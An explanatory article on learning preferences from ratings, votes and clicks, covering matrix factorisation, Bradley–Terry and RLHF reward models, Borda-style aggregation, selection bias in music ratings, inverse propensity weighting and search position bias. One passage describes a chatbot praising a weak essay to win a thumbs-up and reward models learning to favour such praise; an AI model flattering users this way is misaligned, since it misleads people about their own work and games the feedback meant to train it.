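# Learning what users want from ratings and choices when the system shapes the data

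## How ratings and choices become an estimate of what users want

Search engines, recommender systems, chatbots and public leaderboards all depend on estimates of preference, meaning how much a user values an item or an answer. Operators cannot observe preferences directly, so they infer them from feedback, which is any recorded reaction (a star rating, click, purchase, vote, thumbs-up or thumbs-down). They use these estimates to choose what to show next, rank products or models, and train later versions of the system. The people who give feedback are usually users of the same system, so what it shows them can affect whether and how they react.

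### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a reaction a user gives to express an opinion, such as one to five stars for a film or a vote for the better of two answers. Implicit feedback is behaviour that has some other purpose but that a company treats as a sign of preference. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, include purchases, browsing history, search patterns and even mouse movements as implicit feedback.

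Implicit feedback is plentiful because it takes the user no effort, but it is harder to interpret. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, worked from television viewing records with no ratings. A viewer who never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it, so the records contain no clear negative reactions. Positive reactions are also uncertain, since a purchase may be a gift and a television may be on while the viewer sleeps. Someone may watch a favourite film once and a merely agreeable series every week, so Hu and colleagues treat a high count as grounds for confidence that the user likes the item, not as a measure of how much. Clicks and purchases also tend to come before the user has tried the item, and the user may then dislike it. As evidence, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground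 truth, and preference pollution*, point to the number of one-star and two-star reviews that confirmed buyers leave on Amazon.

Whichever kind of feedback a company collects, it gets little from each person. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released more than 100 million ratings of more than 17,000 films by about 500,000 customers. The average customer had rated roughly 200 films, a little over 1% of the catalogue, and many had rated far fewer. *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization* (Mnih and Salakhutdinov, 2007) describes the data as sparse and very imbalanced, and notes that many earlier methods worked poorly for users with very few ratings. A dozen ratings are too few to reveal one person's taste across 17,000 films. The usual solution is to assume that people who agreed in the past will keep agreeing, and to fill the gaps in each user's record using everyone else's.

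### Three estimators

The simplest pooled estimate is the average. If $U_i$ is the set of users who rated item $i$, and $r_{ui}$ is the rating by user $u$, then

$$\bar r_i = \frac{1}{|U_i|}\sum_{u\in U_i} r_{ui}.$$

A click rate is also an average, with ones and zeros in place of stars. The average estimates what the whole population thinks only if the people who rated the item resemble those who did not, and if they all mean the same thing by three stars. Koren and colleagues deal with harsh and generous raters by adding an offset for each user and each item. In their example, the mean over all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* scores 0.5 above it, and a critical user named Joe rates 0.3 below it, so Joe's estimated rating of *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9.

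That estimate contains nothing about Joe's particular taste. Matrix factorisation adds it. The method gives each user a vector $p_u$ and each item a vector $q_i$, typically with 20 to 100 entries, and predicts the rating from their inner product:

$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_i + b_u + q_i^{\top}p_u,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean and $b_i$ and $b_u$ are the offsets. Suppose that the vectors have only two entries, that Joe's is (1, −0.5) and that the one for *Titanic* is (0.6, 0.4). Their inner product is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the prediction rises from 3.9 to 4.3. Nobody decides beforehand what the entries stand for. When Koren and colleagues factorised the Netflix data, the first entry turned out to separate lowbrow comedies and horror from serious drama with strong female leads.

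The computer finds the vectors by minimising squared error plus a penalty:

$$\min_{p,q,b}\ \sum_{(u,i)\in\kappa}\left(r_{ui}-\hat r_{ui}\right)^2+\lambda\left(\lVert p_u\rVert^2+\lVert q_i\rVert^2+b_u^2+b_i^2\right).$$

One common procedure takes the known ratings one at a time, computes the error of the current prediction, and adjusts both vectors slightly to reduce it. The penalty, called regularisation, keeps the vectors' entries small. Without it, a model with fifty adjustable numbers for a user who has rated three films would fit those three ratings perfectly but predict the user's other ratings poorly.

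The set $\kappa$ contains only the pairs for which a rating exists, so the fit leaves out opinions that users did not give. The Netflix contest left them out too, since it scored entrants on about 3 million held-out ratings from the same customers. A low error there is good evidence about films that people chose to rate and weaker evidence about the rest. For implicit feedback, Hu and colleagues instead sum over every user and item. They set the target to 1 if the user ever consumed the item and 0 otherwise, and weight each squared error by $1+\alpha r_{ui}$, where $r_{ui}$ is now the amount of viewing and $\alpha = 40$ worked well. A show that someone never watched therefore counts as weak evidence of dislike, even if they did not know it existed.

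Where feedback consists of choices between two options, analysts commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. Each option $i$ has a score $s_i$, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}=\sigma(s_i-s_j),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the scores under which the observed votes would have been most probable. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of times that $i$ beat $j$, the scores maximise

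$$\sum_{i\neq j} n_{ij}\,\log\sigma(s_i-s_j).$$

With two options, the solution is $s_A-s_B=\ln(n_{AB}/n_{BA})$, the logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to B's wins. Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same number to every score changes no probability. With more options, chains of comparisons place two options on the same scale even if nobody compared them directly.

The same formula trains reward models, which score a chatbot's answers in place of a human judge. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual recipe: generate several answers to a prompt, ask people which is better, and adjust a neural network so that the better answer gets the higher score. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

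$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is the Bradley–Terry likelihood with a network $r_\theta$ in place of a table of scores. The network can therefore score answers that no human has seen. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports on a version built around OpenAI's GPT-3, in which labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, but those pairs are not 36 independent pieces of evidence. When the researchers shuffled all pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for straying far from the original model. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

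### What pooling hides

Suppose that 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of value, that the other 40% prefer B by 10 units, and that everyone always votes for the answer they prefer. A wins 60% of the votes, so the fitted Bradley–Terry gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 in favour of A, even though mean utility is higher for B by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units. If the minority instead preferred B by only 0.1 units, the votes and the fitted gap would be the same, but mean utility would be higher for A by 0.56 units. The two populations can't be distinguished by collecting more votes, because each vote records which answer a user prefers but not by how much.

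Votes reveal a little more about the strength of preferences when users vote inconsistently. If each person's votes follow their own Bradley–Terry model, someone who barely prefers A will sometimes choose B, and many repeated votes by that person would reveal the size of the preference. But the votes are pooled without labels showing who cast them. Suppose a 60% majority prefers A by 3 units, the minority prefers B by 10, and each person votes for A with probability $\sigma$ of their own utility difference. The majority then choose A 95% of the time and the minority almost never do, so A wins about 57% of all votes, although B is better on average by 2.2 units. This happens because the logistic curve flattens out, so beyond a few units a stronger preference hardly changes the vote. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the related point that even if a family of models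 can explain every individual's choices, it may contain no model that explains the population's choices.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the pooled fit recovers instead. They define the Borda count of an option as the average probability that it beats an option from the set:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a,b),$$

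where $\mathcal A$ is the set of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of all votes between $a$ and $b$ that go to $a$. Up to a rescaling this is the voting rule of the same name, in which a candidate earns points for every rival ranked below. Their theorem is that the fitted Bradley–Terry scores put the options in exactly the order of their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. In effect the fit replaces each user's utility for an option with the option's position in that user's own ordering, which is why a preference of 10 units and one of 0.1 can count alike.

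A Borda winner is not always the option that would win every head-to-head vote. Suppose 60% of users rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Votes won against A | Against B | Against C | Average against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both B and C, yet B has the higher Borda count and so the higher fitted score. Without C in the set, A would come first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses that RLHF inherits from Borda. Unlike an election, which has a fixed list of candidates, a chatbot generates the options itself, and its developers change the chatbot as the votes come in. The fit also depends on which pairs people see. If comparisons with C were rare enough, A would come first even if nobody's opinion changed.

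Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling users' data still ranks options by mean utility when users' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, with a mild condition on its shape. Roughly, this means disagreement must not be lopsided. It is lopsided in the 60/40 case, where the difference in utility between A and B has a median of +1 and a mean of −3.4. The paper's own example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training on customers' votes suppresses information that matters a great deal to the rest.

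The researchers also tested the effect on real data. In one half of the HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful of two answers, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into harmful output. The model trained on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts, the model trained on the helpfulness half for 52.4%, and the pooled model for 25.1%. As a remedy, the researchers estimated a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. The better of two variants lowered the rate to 13.4%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard pooled model. The researchers did not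 train a chatbot with these models, so the results show only how the reward models score fixed pairs of answers.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put a bound on the loss. RLHF, they write, fits the utility of a "mythical user" who best explains votes cast by people who disagree. They define distortion as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers in the worst case. Each user in their setting has utilities between 0 and 1 and votes with probability $\sigma(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y)))$, so that a larger $\beta$ means more consistent voting. If each user casts one vote, every possible method has a distortion of at least

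$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

At $\beta=5$ this lower bound is about 2.5, so for some populations no method could get more than about 40% of the achievable average. RLHF does worse. Its distortion is at least about $\beta$ when the model may move freely from its starting point, and it can grow exponentially in $\beta$ when developers keep the model close to that point, as they normally do. These are worst cases over all conceivable populations, so they limit what votes can guarantee but don't measure how much any actual chatbot loses.

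Mean utility may also not be the right target. It gives more weight to people with stronger preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Star ratings may not recover mean utility anyway. A regression on true utilities would, but a five-star scale cuts off strong feelings at the top and bottom, and one person may give four stars where another with the same opinion gives five.

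### Measurement contamination

Everything so far took the feedback as given. Measurement contamination is the dependence of feedback on the system under study, the one whose quality, or whose users' preferences, someone hopes to learn from that feedback. It differs from random noise in what happens as data accumulate. Write a rating as

$$r_{ui}=v_{ui}+d_{ui}+\varepsilon_{ui},$$

with $v$ for what the user thinks of the item, $d$ for the system's influence and $\varepsilon$ for accidents such as a bad mood or a slip of the thumb. If the accidents average zero and have a spread of one star, their effect on a mean of 100 independent ratings is about 0.1 stars, and on a mean of 10,000 about 0.01. If the system adds 0.2 stars to every rating, the error from that source is 0.2 stars at any sample size, and a large sample merely gives a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value. The 60/40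 case is a different trouble from either one. Those votes are honest, complete and free of the system's influence, and the estimate still goes wrong, so removing contamination would not cure it.

The system's influence tends to differ from item to item, because it gives some items more prominence or higher predicted scores than others. This can change how items rank, whereas the same shift for every item would not.

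A system can contaminate feedback in four ways, two of which are well established in research on recommenders. It can affect which reactions are recorded. If a streaming service puts one series on its home screen and makes another hard to find, the first may collect thousands of ratings and the second only a handful, even though every rating may be sincere. A system can also affect how people judge an item. A viewer who reads "we think you'll give this 4.5 stars" before a film may rate it higher than she otherwise would have, and experiments with films, songs and comments have measured such shifts.

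Adomavicius and colleagues describe the two problems as failures of separate properties that preference data should have. Data are representative if the recorded pairs of users and items are an unbiased sample of all possible pairs. Teenagers' ratings of horror films, for example, would not be representative of film ratings in general. Data are independent if a rating depends only on the user's judgement of the item and not on the prediction the system showed beforehand. If a service asked a random sample of customers about a random sample of films but showed its own prediction above each question, the data would be representative but not independent. The operator can only partly control representativeness, because people look for things they expect to like even without a recommender, and a recommender amplifies that skew. If the operator can estimate how likely each reaction was to be recorded,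 it can give more weight to the less likely ones, a correction known as inverse propensity weighting.

Ratings need to be independent of the system's predictions for evaluation as well as for training. Suppose a viewer would have given a film 3 stars, but sees a prediction of 4 and gives it 3.5. The prediction's recorded error is half a star, when its real error was a whole star. The company trains its next model on the 3.5 and also overestimates the accuracy of its current model.

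The other two routes can leave both properties intact. In one, the system changes what the user wants. A music service that plays a listener mostly ambient music for six months may give her a real taste for it, and her high ratings at the end are then accurate reports of a preference that the service helped create. Koren and colleagues allow for changing tastes by letting the user vector vary over time. Their example is a fan of psychological thrillers who becomes a fan of crime dramas a year later. Their model can track such a change, but it does not distinguish changes the recommender caused from those that would have happened anyway.

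Finally, a system can influence ratings by pleasing users without helping them. For example, a student asks a chatbot about a weak essay, the chatbot praises it, and she presses thumbs-up. Her reaction is recorded, no displayed score influenced it, and she still wants a better essay. The thumbs-up shows that she was pleased, but it is weak evidence that the answer helped her. If praise gets more thumbs-ups than criticism, a reward model trained on those ratings will score praise higher, whether or not anyone intended it.

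The literature has three terms for parts of this, though none fits the flattered student very well. Adomavicius and colleagues use "preference pollution" for the effect of a displayed recommendation on the rating that follows it. "Algorithmic confounding" usually refers to the difficulty of distinguishing what users like from what a recommender showed them. "Closed-loop feedback" refers to the cycle in which a system's output shapes the behaviour it is later trained on.

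## Music ratings: users choose what they rate

High ratings greatly outnumber low ones on most sites with star ratings. In 2009, about 90% of YouTube ratings were the maximum five stars. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, consider two explanations. People may like most of what a site offers, or they may like little of it and seldom rate what they don't like. The site's own records fit both explanations because they lack ratings for the items people chose not to rate.

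### The LaunchCast study

Yahoo! ran an internet radio service called LaunchCast, whose listeners could rate the current song from one to five stars and so influence what played next. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) used the service to collect some of the ratings that people normally withhold. Between 22 August and 12 September 2006, 35,786 listeners in the United States followed a link in the player to a questionnaire and ten songs drawn at random from a fixed list of 1,000. They could play a thirty-second clip of each song before rating it. The researchers compared these ratings with those the same people had already volunteered for songs on the list during normal listening. Most of the results cover the 5,400 participants who had volunteered at least ten such ratings.

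Most of the random songs got low ratings. Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer for these songs than among the volunteered ratings. Three well-known sets of film ratings, including the Netflix data, also have a much higher share of high ratings than the random songs do.

People might rate a clip in a survey differently from a song on the radio, so the researchers compared ratings in about 1,700 cases where the same person had rated the same song both ways. The two ratings agreed well. But these were all songs that people had chosen to rate, so the survey could still have lowered ratings of the others.

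The researchers also estimated propensities. The propensity for five stars is the chance that a listener who would give a song five stars had rated it. Using data from 400 participants, they divided the share of all listener–song pairs with a volunteered five-star rating by the share of randomly chosen songs that got five stars, and did the same for the other ratings. The table shows the results beside the questionnaire answers, assuming that the five opinions correspond to the five possible star ratings.

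| Opinion of the song | Say they rate such songs "very often" | Estimated propensity |
|---|---|---|
| Hate it (1 star) | 77.6% | 1.4% |
| Don't like it (2) | 64.2% | 1.1% |
| Neutral (3) | 36.5% | 2.7% |
| Like it (4) | 72.6% | 6.3% |
| Love it (5) | 93.9% | 22.5% |

About 65% of respondents also said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. The dip in the middle of the questionnaire answers makes sense because rating songs was the only way LaunchCast listeners could control the playlist. They had a reason to rate songs they loved or hated, but little reason to rate songs they didn't mind. Marlin and colleagues expect other services to show some bias of this kind, though its form would depend on what users gain by rating.

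The two columns differ on hated songs. Listeners say they rate them almost as readily as loved ones, yet the propensity for five stars is 16 times the propensity for one star. This is probably because the question was about songs the listener hears, while the propensity covers all 1,000 songs on the list. LaunchCast chose songs partly from past ratings, so listeners would seldom have heard the ones they hated. If the self-reports are roughly right, most of the gap comes from which songs listeners heard, not from reluctance to give low ratings.

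Propensities this uneven can badly distort an average. If the five opinions were equally common, the true mean would be 3.0 stars, but the volunteered ratings would average about 4.4.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

Statisticians classify gaps in data by what the gaps depend on. Ratings are missing completely at random if the gaps don't depend on any rating. They are missing at random if the gaps depend only on ratings that the service has. For example, LaunchCast might play folk songs to a listener because she gave earlier folk songs five stars, and she might rate every song she hears. Ratings are missing not at random if the chance that a rating is missing depends on what it would have been, as when she doesn't rate a song because it bores her.

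The distinction matters because it determines whether an analyst can ignore the gaps. Let $x^{obs}$ be the recorded ratings, $x^{mis}$ the absent ones and $R$ the pattern of gaps. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the rating model and $\mu$ for those of the process that produces the gaps. The likelihood of the whole record is

$$P(R,x^{obs}\mid\theta,\mu)=\int P(R\mid x^{obs},x^{mis},\mu)\,P(x^{obs},x^{mis}\mid\theta)\,dx^{mis}.$$

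If the ratings are missing at random, the first factor does not depend on $x^{mis}$ and moves outside the integral. The expression becomes $P(R\mid x^{obs},\mu)\,P(x^{obs}\mid\theta)$, so an analyst can estimate $\theta$ from the recorded ratings alone. If the ratings are missing not at random, the factor stays inside the integral, and leaving it out biases the estimate.

A simple average can still be biased when ratings are missing at random, as in the folk example, where the listener's mean rating would be too high. For this reason, Marlin and colleagues caution that the difference between the two LaunchCast distributions does not by itself prove that ratings are missing not at random. They base their argument on the distributions and the questionnaire together.

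Testing on held-out volunteered ratings, as the Netflix contest did, does not expose the problem. Marlin and colleagues give the extreme case of a site where people only record five-star ratings. A model trained there will predict five stars for everything and make no errors on the held-out ratings, even if every unrated item deserves one star. A milder version happened with the LaunchCast data. *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009) compared a model that groups listeners by taste with versions that also allow the chance of a rating to depend on its value. The extended versions were better at predicting ratings of random songs but worse at predicting volunteered ratings. Had Yahoo! tested only on volunteered ratings, it would have chosen the model that was worse for songs a listener had not yet rated.

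### Inverse propensity weighting

Suppose a listener would give 5 stars to 200 of 1,000 songs and 2 stars to the other 800, so her true mean is 2.6. She rates each song she likes with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.05. On average, she gives 100 five-star ratings and 40 two-star ratings, with a mean of (500 + 80)/140 ≈ 4.14.

Inverse propensity weighting weights each rating by 1/propensity. Each five-star rating counts twice and each two-star rating counts twenty times, so the 140 ratings represent 200 + 800 = 1,000 songs. The weighted total is 100 × 2 × 5 + 40 × 20 × 2 = 2,600, and dividing by 1,000 songs again gives an average of 2.6.

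The general argument takes one line. Let $O_{ui}$ be 1 if user $u$ rated item $i$ and 0 otherwise, let $p_{ui}$ be the propensity, and let $N$ be the number of user–item pairs. Since the average value of $O_{ui}$ is $p_{ui}$,

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac1N\sum_{u,i}\frac{O_{ui}\,r_{ui}}{p_{ui}}\right]=\frac1N\sum_{u,i}\frac{p_{ui}\,r_{ui}}{p_{ui}}=\frac1N\sum_{u,i}r_{ui}.$$

The weighted estimate is therefore unbiased, even if one rating makes another more likely. The estimate requires every propensity to be above zero. If the listener never rated songs she disliked, there would be no two-star ratings to scale up.

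The cost is a larger random error. If the gaps are independent of one another, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac1{N^2}\sum_{u,i}r_{ui}^2\,\frac{1-p_{ui}}{p_{ui}},$$

and the fraction grows without limit as a propensity approaches zero. In the example the standard deviation is about 0.26 stars, and the two-star songs account for 92% of the variance. If the listener rated those songs with probability 0.005, the estimate would depend on about four ratings, each counted 200 times, and the standard deviation would be 0.8.

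Plain weighting can also behave oddly. If she happens to give 50 two-star ratings instead of 40, the estimate rises from 2.6 to 3.0, although all the extra ratings are low. The self-normalised estimator avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$:

$$\frac{\sum_{u,i} O_{ui}\,r_{ui}/p_{ui}}{\sum_{u,i} O_{ui}/p_{ui}}.$$

With the ten extra ratings, the self-normalised estimate is 3,000/1,200 = 2.5, which is a smaller error. Its standard deviation in the example is about 0.08, but it has a small bias that shrinks as data accumulate. Another common fix is to set a minimum propensity so that no rating gets an enormous weight, though this brings back some of the original bias. With a minimum of 0.1, the self-normalised estimate in the example is 3.0.

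Doubly robust estimation starts from a guess $m_{ui}$ for every rating, recorded or not, and uses the weights only to correct the guesses:

$$\frac1N\sum_{u,i}\left[m_{ui}+\frac{O_{ui}\,(r_{ui}-m_{ui})}{p_{ui}}\right].$$

If the propensities are right, the correction averages $r_{ui}-m_{ui}$, so the guess cancels out. If the guesses are right, the correction averages zero even with wrong propensities. The variance now depends on the errors $r_{ui}-m_{ui}$ instead of the full ratings. With guesses of 4.5 for the songs she likes and 2.2 for the rest, the standard deviation falls from 0.26 to 0.026. *TDR-CL* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) proves that the variance still tends to infinity as propensities approach zero.

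The doubly robust estimator is robust to errors in either the guessed ratings or the propensities, but not in both, and with volunteered ratings the two errors tend to occur together. An analyst who ignored the selection would guess 4.14 for every song, the mean of the recorded ratings, and assume a propensity of 0.14 for every song, because the listener rated 140 of 1,000. The doubly robust estimate would then also be 4.14.

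### Results on songs and coats

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied these weights to matrix factorisation in *Recommendations as Treatments*. They divide each squared error in the training objective by the rating's propensity and leave the rest of the method unchanged. The same weights can correct test scores, including those an operator computes for a new recommender from an older one's logs.

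In a simulation based on film ratings, the researchers knew every true rating and set the propensities so that about 5% of ratings were visible. They tested two sets of predictions. The first predicted five stars for some films whose true rating was one, and the second predicted five stars for an equal number whose true rating was four. The true mean errors were 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. The unweighted test estimated them as 0.011 and 0.173, wrongly ranking the first set as far more accurate, because people rarely rated one-star films and so the test rarely included them. The weighted test's estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

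The researchers also used two real datasets that included ratings of randomly chosen items. The first was the public LaunchCast dataset, which has more than 300,000 ratings of songs that 15,400 listeners chose to rate, plus ratings of ten random songs from each of 5,400 of those listeners. For the second, the researchers asked 290 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to find the coat they most wanted in a mock shop with 300 coats. Each worker then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. For both datasets, the researchers trained on the ratings of items people had chosen and tested on the ratings of random items.

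| | Songs: mean absolute error | Songs: mean squared error | Coats: mean absolute error | Coats: mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix factorisation | 1.154 | 1.891 | 0.920 | 1.202 |
| Matrix factorisation with weights | 0.810 | 0.989 | 0.860 | 1.093 |
| Joint model of ratings and gaps | 1.177 | 2.175 | 0.884 | 1.214 |

Weighting cut the squared error by 48% for songs and 9% for coats. The joint model, which other researchers developed earlier, estimates both the ratings and why some are missing. For songs, it did worse than ordinary matrix factorisation.

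Some of the difference between songs and coats may come from how the researchers obtained the propensities. For songs they used Bayes' rule,

$$P(O=1\mid r)=\frac{P(r\mid O=1)\,P(O=1)}{P(r)}.$$

Both terms in the numerator come from the volunteered ratings, but the denominator is the share of all songs that deserve $r$ stars. To estimate it, the researchers set aside 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, and tested on the rest. For coats they used no random ratings, and instead predicted whether a worker would rate a coat from the worker's sex, age group, location and interest in fashion, and from the coat's type, colour and promotion in the shop. Selection may also have been milder in the coat shop, and the two datasets aren't enough to separate that explanation from the difference in method.

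Later results for plain weighting were weaker. Li and colleagues tested it on the same two datasets and found a squared error of 0.2496 for songs, compared with 0.2494 for unweighted matrix factorisation. For coats, the error fell from 0.2448 to 0.2389. These errors are on a different scale from those in the table, so only the relative changes are comparable. A plain doubly robust method had an error of 0.2420 for songs. The researchers' own variant, which adjusts the guessed errors until the weighted corrections to them sum to zero, had the lowest error, 0.2115. Another version of the same idea had an error of 0.2577, worse than no correction, although it ranked songs better than the uncorrected model. Li and colleagues estimated their propensities without random ratings, which may be why plain weighting did not produce the large gain for songs that Schnabel and colleagues found.

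### Estimating propensities from volunteered ratings

An operator sometimes knows the propensities because it set them. An advertising system that picks adverts at random can log the probability of each pick, and a search engine can shuffle its results to measure how position affects clicks. When users decide what to rate, the operator has to estimate the propensities, and it needs more than the volunteered ratings to do so.

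In the example, the record contains 100 five-star ratings, 40 two-star ratings and 860 gaps. In truth, 200 songs were good and had a propensity of 0.5, and the other 800 had a propensity of 0.05. But 500 good songs with a propensity of 0.2 and 500 others with a propensity of 0.08 would on average produce the same record, with a mean of 3.5. A propensity of 0.14 for every song would also produce it, with a mean of 4.14. Even if we knew that every song deserves either 2 or 5 stars, we could conclude only that the mean lies between 2.3 (if every gap is a 2) and 4.88 (if every gap is a 5), and more listeners of the same kind would not narrow that range.

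The same holds for a five-star scale. For each of the five values, the record gives the share of all pairs with a recorded rating of that value, which is the product $P(O=1\mid r)\,P(r)$. The nine unknowns are the five propensities and four of the five opinion shares, since the shares add up to one. Five equations can't determine nine unknowns, so the analyst needs either other data or an assumption.

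A small random sample is enough to supply the missing shares. Marlin and colleagues used 4,000 ratings from 400 listeners, who rated ten random songs each. With propensities from that sample, their model of listener groups had a mean absolute error of 0.71 stars on random songs, compared with 1.21 for the same kind of model without propensities.

If propensities depend only on the star value and come from Bayes' rule, the weighted mean of the volunteered ratings exactly equals the mean of the random sample, so the volunteered ratings add nothing to the estimate of the overall level. They are useful for telling songs and listeners apart, which a few thousand random ratings can't do. That use assumes that a five-star opinion has the same chance of being recorded for every song and listener, which fails if the service promotes some songs heavily. In the LaunchCast sample, only the songs were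 random. Listeners chose whether to take part, and people who follow a link to a survey may rate differently from those who don't. Random songs are also mostly songs that people dislike, so a service that played them on air would annoy its listeners.

Without random ratings, the analyst has to assume something about why some ratings are missing. The coat study assumed that, given the features of the worker and the coat, the worker's opinion of that coat has no further effect on whether they rate it. This assumption rules out the dependence that makes ratings missing not at random. If every song in the example had the same features, the method would give each a propensity of 0.14 and leave the mean at 4.14.

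A less drastic assumption is that the chance of a listener rating a song depends on the rating they would give it, in the same way for every song, and that listeners fall into a limited number of taste groups. The pattern of who rated what then carries some information about the missing ratings. Using such models on synthetic data, Marlin, Roweis and Zemel accurately recovered both the ratings and the chances of rating, or propensities, in *Unsupervised Learning with Non-Ignorable Missing Data*. On the LaunchCast data, Marlin and colleagues found that a model that learned the propensities itself beat the model that ignored the missing ratings, but did far worse than the version with fixed propensities. It settled on a solution in which almost every missing rating was a two, even though the researchers had started it from propensities estimated with ratings of randomly chosen songs and penalised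 it for moving away from them. Marlin points out in *Missing Data Problems in Machine Learning* that a wrong model of why ratings are missing still leaves the estimates biased.

Schnabel and colleagues are more optimistic about rough propensities. In their film simulation, weighting with badly estimated propensities never did worse than no weighting. But propensities in that simulation depended only on the star value, as their estimator assumed. The result therefore shows that weighting can tolerate noisy estimates, but the simulation didn't test a wrong assumption about why people rate.

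Yixin Wang, Dawen Liang, Laurent Charlin and David Blei proposed the "deconfounded recommender", which tries to do without random ratings by looking for hidden causes in the record of who rated what. A fan of horror films watches many of them and also rates them highly, so her taste affects both which films she rates and the ratings she gives. The method first fits a factor model to the yes-or-no record of which items each user rated. It then adds that model's output to the rating model as a substitute for the hidden taste. If the substitute captures everything that affects both which items users rate and how they rate them, the missing ratings don't bias the predictions.

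The method can detect a hidden cause only if it affects exposure to several items, so it has to assume that no hidden cause acts on one item alone. This assumption fails when a person's opinion of a particular song affects whether they rate it. Suppose each listener in the example likes a random fifth of the songs, with no pattern across songs or listeners. Every entry in the yes-or-no record is then an independent draw with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. The factor model finds no structure, so the substitute is the same for everyone and the estimated mean stays at 4.14.

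Statisticians have also objected to the general technique behind the method. The substitute is reliable only if the record of what someone rated determines their hidden taste almost exactly. But then people with the same hidden taste have rated nearly the same items, and they have given almost no ratings to other items. The rating model has to extrapolate to those items from its assumed formula, and volunteered ratings cannot be used to check that formula.

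## Search clicks: position decides what gets seen

Whether people click a search result depends heavily on its rank, because they start at the top and often stop before the bottom. Researchers call this position bias. Gaps in music ratings depend partly on what listeners think of the songs. Position bias is easier to study than those gaps because the search operator chooses the ranks and can change them to see how clicks change.

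### Where searchers look and click

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eye movements of Cornell undergraduates using Google. They recruited 34 students and got usable recordings from 29. Each student answered the same ten questions using their own search queries. For some questions they had to find a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and for others a fact, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain.

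The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often, but clicked the first far more. They looked much less often at results below about the sixth, which they usually had to scroll to see. They mostly read downwards. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second in 83% of cases and at the fourth in 48%.

The extra clicks on the first result could mean that Google put the better result first. To test this, the researchers recruited 22 more students and got usable recordings from 16. Six saw Google's normal results, five saw the top two results in swapped order, and five saw the whole page in reverse. A proxy server made the changes before the page reached the student, and no student suspected anything. Separate judges compared how promising the results' titles and snippets looked. The table shows clicks on the top two results, excluding pages where the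 judges rated them equal.

| Order shown | Better result | Clicked first only | Clicked second only | Clicked both | Clicked neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 | 2 | 17 |

On normal pages, students who clicked only one of the top two results chose the better one 19 times out of 20 when it came first, but only 2 times out of 7 when it came second. Perhaps the gap in quality was larger when Google's first result was the better one. The swapped pages help to check this, because they put Google's first choice second. When the judges also preferred that result, students chose it only 7 times out of 17. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, since students seem to rely on the search engine to put the best result first. The counts are small, and each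 student contributed several pages, so the evidence is weaker than if each page had come from a different student.

Relevance still affected what students clicked. The average rank of a clicked result was 2.66 on normal pages and 4.03 on reversed pages. It would have stayed at 2.66 if only position had mattered, and risen to about 8.3 on a reversed page of ten if students had clicked the same results wherever they appeared. Students also made fewer clicks on reversed pages, 0.64 per query instead of 0.80, and the results they clicked were less relevant on average. A click therefore depends partly on the quality of the other results on the page.

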